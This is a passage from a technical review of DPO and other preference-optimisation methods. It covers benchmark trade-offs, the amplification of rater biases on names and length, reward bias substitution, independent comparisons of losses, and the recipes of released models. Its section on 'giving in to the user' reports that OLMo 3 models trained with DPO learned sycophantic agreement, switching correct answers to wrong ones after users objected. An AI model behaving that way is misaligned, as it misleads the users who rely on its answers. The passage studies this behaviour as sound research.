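| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

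The best chat model lost 21 points in school mathematics and 7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Halving the learning rate nearly eliminated both losses and kept two-thirds of the gain in chat. Gemma-2-9B-it showed no such trade-off. Its win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 87.4% to 88.0%.

DPO can do similar damage. In an earlier test on the same Llama model, DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 68.7% to 49.8% and SimPO lowered it to 50.7%. On the Base version, the score fell from 46.3% to 38.7% with DPO and to 31.5% with SimPO. Adding a supervised term to SimPO recovered about 8 points on GSM8K but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points.

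Raising γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs but also lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses, and beyond some point the answers got worse.

### Names and formatting

To test how DPO affects a feature unrelated to quality, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and had 60 simulated raters label the pairs. When two responses differed only in the signature, the raters on average preferred names typical of women about 72% of the time and names typical of Black Americans about 67% of the time. Before DPO, the fine-tuned models used the favoured kind of name about half the time. After DPO, the probability that they used it was between 96% and 99%.

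The formula for the optimal policy predicts this. A win rate of 72% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.95, so with a beta of 0.1 the log-odds of the favoured kind of response should rise by 9.5, making it almost certain. RLHF with the same beta and an accurate reward model would approach the same result. The data determines the direction of the bias, and the weak KL penalty lets a moderate preference grow until nearly every response shows it. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but a developer has to name the feature in advance.

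DPO amplifies formatting less consistently than length. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, it greatly exaggerated a small difference in bold headings, but every pair in the data had this difference. On MultiPref, where raters favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62% on the smaller model and from 56% to 57% on the larger one, and both changes were within the noise. One possible reason is that only 26% of the judgments compared a formatted response with an unformatted one, while 59% involved a clear difference in length.

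### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting a reward for one feature can shift optimisation towards others. If length and a confident tone both raise a model's reward, penalising length makes a confident tone the easier way to get a high reward.

Their main theorem is about checking such a correction by measuring the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses, as developers typically do. It shows that no score computed this way can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or removes something useful, even if the true reward is also used to compute the score. The proof constructs four cases that have the same rewards and test data and differ only in the reference model, yet training leads to a different outcome in each. It does not show that such cases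 are common.

A second theorem states that the outcomes can be distinguished by also examining responses from the policies trained with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by how those policies differ in true reward and in other features. The theorem is useful in practice as a checklist of measurements. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of them.

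In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained using GRPO and a reward model, with either no length penalty or one of two strengths, and four runs for each setting. Between no penalty and the stronger one, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy and the tendency to give in to the user didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence, because short answers also leave less room for hedging and for working towards an answer.

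They also retested two published length corrections by having five reward models choose the best of several responses. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones. In three of those four, this preference was stronger than the model's original length bias, whether that had been towards longer or shorter responses.

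The paper extends its framework to DPO's implicit rewards, but its experiments don't include a DPO training run. The theorems also assume that one corrects the reward before optimising it, whereas R-DPO changes the reward and the policy together. The nearest direct test is Ferrara and colleagues' R-DPO run with an α of 0.02. The length-adjusted share of formatted answers was 70%, compared with 62% for DPO, but the penalty had already cut the answers to less than half their original length. At an α of 0.005, the share was 63%, too close to DPO's to count as a difference.

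## Independent comparisons and the recipes of released models

The developers of the winning method reported most of the gains described so far, and they also chose the models, the data and the settings of its rivals. A fairer test uses each loss to train the same starting model on the same data, with about equal effort spent tuning each one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on eight losses, none of which they had invented, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Their experiments took 651 GPU-days.

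### Eight losses with careful tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues call four of the losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, pairwise because they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO needs no reference model and scores a response by its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the response's typical probability per token. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise. Like KTO and DIL-BCE, they give each response its own term, although Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term.

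For each loss and model, the researchers tried at least six values of beta, mostly with three or four learning rates. The table shows the best result from each search, in per cent. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, and the mathematics figures are average accuracies across six tests.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics |
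|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
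| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Plain DPO had or tied for the best score in three of the four columns. On Llama 3.1 8B it was 1.4 points behind ORPO, but ORPO's lead came from one especially good setting. Averaged over each loss's three best settings, DPO scored 26.2%, ORPO 25.7%, and IPO and SimPO both about 27%. Reporting only the best runs could have made ORPO look like an improvement on DPO.

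The clearest difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one by at least 3.6 points, and the same ordering held on Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen model. The two types hardly differed on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

DPO's best beta varied with the task and model. For chat, it was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.005 on Mistral-7B and 0.01 on the smaller Llama, while for mathematics it was 0.05 to 0.1. The usual default of 0.1 is 10 to 33 times the best value for chat, so a study that uses this default for DPO on UltraFeedback may well be comparing its own method with a weak baseline.

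Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested ORPO and ASFT, which originally included a supervised term, with and without that term on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been fine-tuned. Removing the term raised ORPO's win rate from 13.4% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 11.4% to 16.4%. However, the supervised term had at least as much weight as the preference term in these runs, so the result is evidence only against a strong supervised term.

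The eight losses didn't include DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift, C2-DPO or ComPO. The chat results also depend on a single preference dataset and on language models as judges, although the mathematics results don't need a judge.

### Why the pointwise losses did worse

DPO does not fix the absolute probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Pointwise losses can control them, but the settings that performed best in the search made little use of this. At first sight, this result is discouraging for efforts to prevent likelihood displacement.

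Suppose training has lowered the preferred response's log-probability by 50 and the dispreferred one's by 150. A rough calculation from the published formulas, using the best betas for Llama 3.1 8B, shows the incentive ratio rising from 1 to only about 1.05 under APO-Zero and NCA, and to 1.13 under Cal-DPO. At this beta, Cal-DPO's target for the preferred response is a gain of 1,667 in log-probability, which few responses could reach, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart.

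The search also included larger betas, which would have protected the preferred response's probability much sooner, but they scored lower. Larger betas have other effects too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that protection. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that keeping the preferred response's probability high does little for ordinary chat.

Gorbatovski and colleagues instead argue that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, which doesn't help it rank the responses. This happens because adding the same amount to both responses' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. They tested this on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units. When they added a bias to the scores for some prompts, pairwise losses ranked responses more accurately in networks of intermediate size. With either type of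 loss, the smallest networks did poorly and the largest did well.

If this explanation is right, the freedom that permits displacement also makes rankings easier to learn. It is unclear whether it applies to real models, since 8 billion parameters should be ample for about 61,000 preference pairs. Training for only one pass through the data may limit learning more than the model's capacity does.

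### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li trained the model on pairs of its own solutions to GSM8K problems, five times with each loss function. The models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. No variant did significantly better, and SimPO, at 38.2%, did significantly worse. Li concludes that new loss functions bring negligible gains and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

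The results are consistent with displacement doing harm in mathematics, but the experiment is too noisy to confirm it. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points and DPO-Positive led it by 3.9, and both methods protect the preferred response's probability. However, DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and Li corrected the significance threshold for 19 comparisons, so a typical variant would have needed a lead of about six points to be statistically significant.

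The results are also uncertain because a software bug fed the examples to the model in the same order whatever the random seed. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with the same loss value. Yet Li's results show a spread in accuracy for every loss function, which is hard to reconcile with identical training. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each. IPO then scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. In this cleaner comparison, the choice of loss function made a difference of about three points, more than the one point Li attributes to it.

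SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which required the preferred response's average log-probability per token to exceed the dispreferred response's by 5. A typical token in the preferred response would then be about 148 times as likely as one in the dispreferred response. On mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues got the best results with a β of 20 and required gaps of 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.05 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

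*ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's beta and gamma are hard to set, and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) calls tuning unavoidable and often burdensome across the common variants. Both papers propose methods that need less tuning.

Li also reports that the ranking reverses at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. Much of this reversal reflects the format of the answers, since the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. When answers are extracted more leniently, Li's figures imply about 80.9% for SimPO and 80.3% for supervised fine-tuning. The differences also nearly disappeared on MATH, a harder test, where five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

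Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned each of 17 algorithms over a grid of three settings with three values each. In more than 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the consistently strong methods included DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning method) and imitation of the best of several samples. However, their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the result is weak evidence about offline DPO. Their judge model was right only about 70% of the time. In all three experiments, DPO did best at the lowest learning rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better.

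In a smaller comparison, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO didn't consistently beat DPO at generating Amazon reviews.

### What developers of released models do

Developers who publish their training recipes rarely compare this many losses, but they test changes on models they intend to release. Their reports also cover more skills than a chat benchmark.

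*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the open model family Tülu 2, showed that DPO trained stably at 70 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 78.9% to 89.5%, but it also made the average answer 37% longer. DPO also clearly lowered scores on TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages.

For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta combined two remedies by adding a supervised term and leaving formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the DPO loss. The preferred and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so the loss would otherwise push their probabilities up in one response and down in the other.

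*Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO by training an early version of the model on UltraFeedback with each. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and adopted it.

This seems to conflict with Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, in which plain DPO performed strongly. But at typical settings, length normalisation also lowers the effective beta to about the values they found best for chat, which may explain part of its benefit.

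OLMo 3, a fully open model family from late 2025, relied more on the choice of data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the 260,000 pairs behind its 7-billion-parameter chat model. In 125,000 of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and the 0.6-billion version wrote the dispreferred one, following the delta learning idea. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

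Other developers have had mixed results with this kind of data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from various pairs of models. The average change over seven benchmarks ranged from −3.0% to +1.6%.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on OLMo 3's preference pairs for reasoning models. At first, DPO made the model less accurate, though the same recipe had caused no such drop in an ordinary dense model. This model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and two mechanisms spread the load evenly among them. The developers had set up these mechanisms for the much higher learning rates of earlier training. With both switched off, DPO improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning. Someone who saw only the benchmark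 scores might have blamed the DPO loss and tried to change it.

### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

In Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, DPO comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Two reports from 2026 explain why developers keep DPO between these two stages.

*Thomson* (2026) describes DPO as a much cheaper way to teach a model its identity and the required output formats before reinforcement learning begins. The recipe adds a supervised component to DPO where a task needs one, rather than using a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. It starts with a broad DPO stage, followed by a second that trains the model to carry out research tasks as an agent.

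*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. It argues that DPO should establish taste and safety before reinforcement learning, which will otherwise sacrifice politeness or a safeguard for a slightly higher completion rate. Reinforcement learning comes last because it is the most expensive and fragile stage, and the only one that teaches an agent judgment about the task, such as when to ask for clarification.

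In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO, but took about six times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. On MATH, it beat DPO by only 0.08 points. Li didn't test reinforcement learning after DPO, which is the order these pipelines use.

### Giving in to the user

A model's benchmark scores can improve while it develops an unwanted behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested for one such behaviour, sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. For each model, they took 1,000 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly, challenged its answers in 11 ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

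OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model switched its answer in 12% of cases after fine-tuning and in 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same. Hardly anything in the preference data could have taught this directly. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of several turns. The user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, and none of those showed the model giving in.

The behaviour came from the models that wrote the responses. The large Qwen3 model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training only on pairs of their responses produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and dispreferred labels were swapped. Across 15 models, each trained on responses from a different pair of writer models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

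DPO's derivation helps explain this. If model C writes every preferred response and model R every dispreferred one, the reward that best explains the labels is log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ), where p is each model's probability for the response. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) )^(1/β)

With a beta of 0.1, the formula multiplies a response's weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if C is twice as likely as R to write it. The policy therefore moves towards anything that distinguishes C from R, including traits that nobody meant to reward. The formula doesn't explain why a trait learned mostly from single answers appears when a user objects, because that depends on how the network generalises.

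Blank and colleagues repeated the training with six other losses (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO), and all of them produced at least as much sycophantic agreement as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised it by less than half as much. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect.

Sycophantic agreement was lower when the responses in the preference data came from a more varied set of models. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, sycophantic agreement rose less than half as much as it did with the full dataset. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, which also used judged responses from many models, slightly reduced it. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the large and small Qwen3 models, the rate was more than double that of the fine-tuned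 model.

### Safety and variety in new domains

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether safety training on one kind of harm carries over to another. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences about cybercrime, then gave them prompts about violence and physical harm. In a second condition, they trained the models on pairs about violence, using a larger teacher model's response as the preferred one and the dataset's original response as the dispreferred one.

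For the OLMo model, the table shows how often three of the methods produced responses to the violence prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

| Method | Trained on cybercrime preferences | Trained on the teacher's responses about violence |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 61.6% | 95.8% |
| ORPO | 41.9% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 46.6% | 96.0% |

The three methods were almost equally safe with the teacher's data, but differed by up to 20 points without it. The second condition also used the teacher's responses for supervised fine-tuning, so that stage may account for much of the improvement. Neither the score nor the refusal rate on SORRY-Bench measures helpfulness.

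Karouzos and colleagues found that training on the teacher's responses greatly reduced the loss of quality in a new domain but led to mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing nearly the same output. They measured the variety of outputs on a summarisation task by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and comparing the summaries' wording, meaning and logical consistency.
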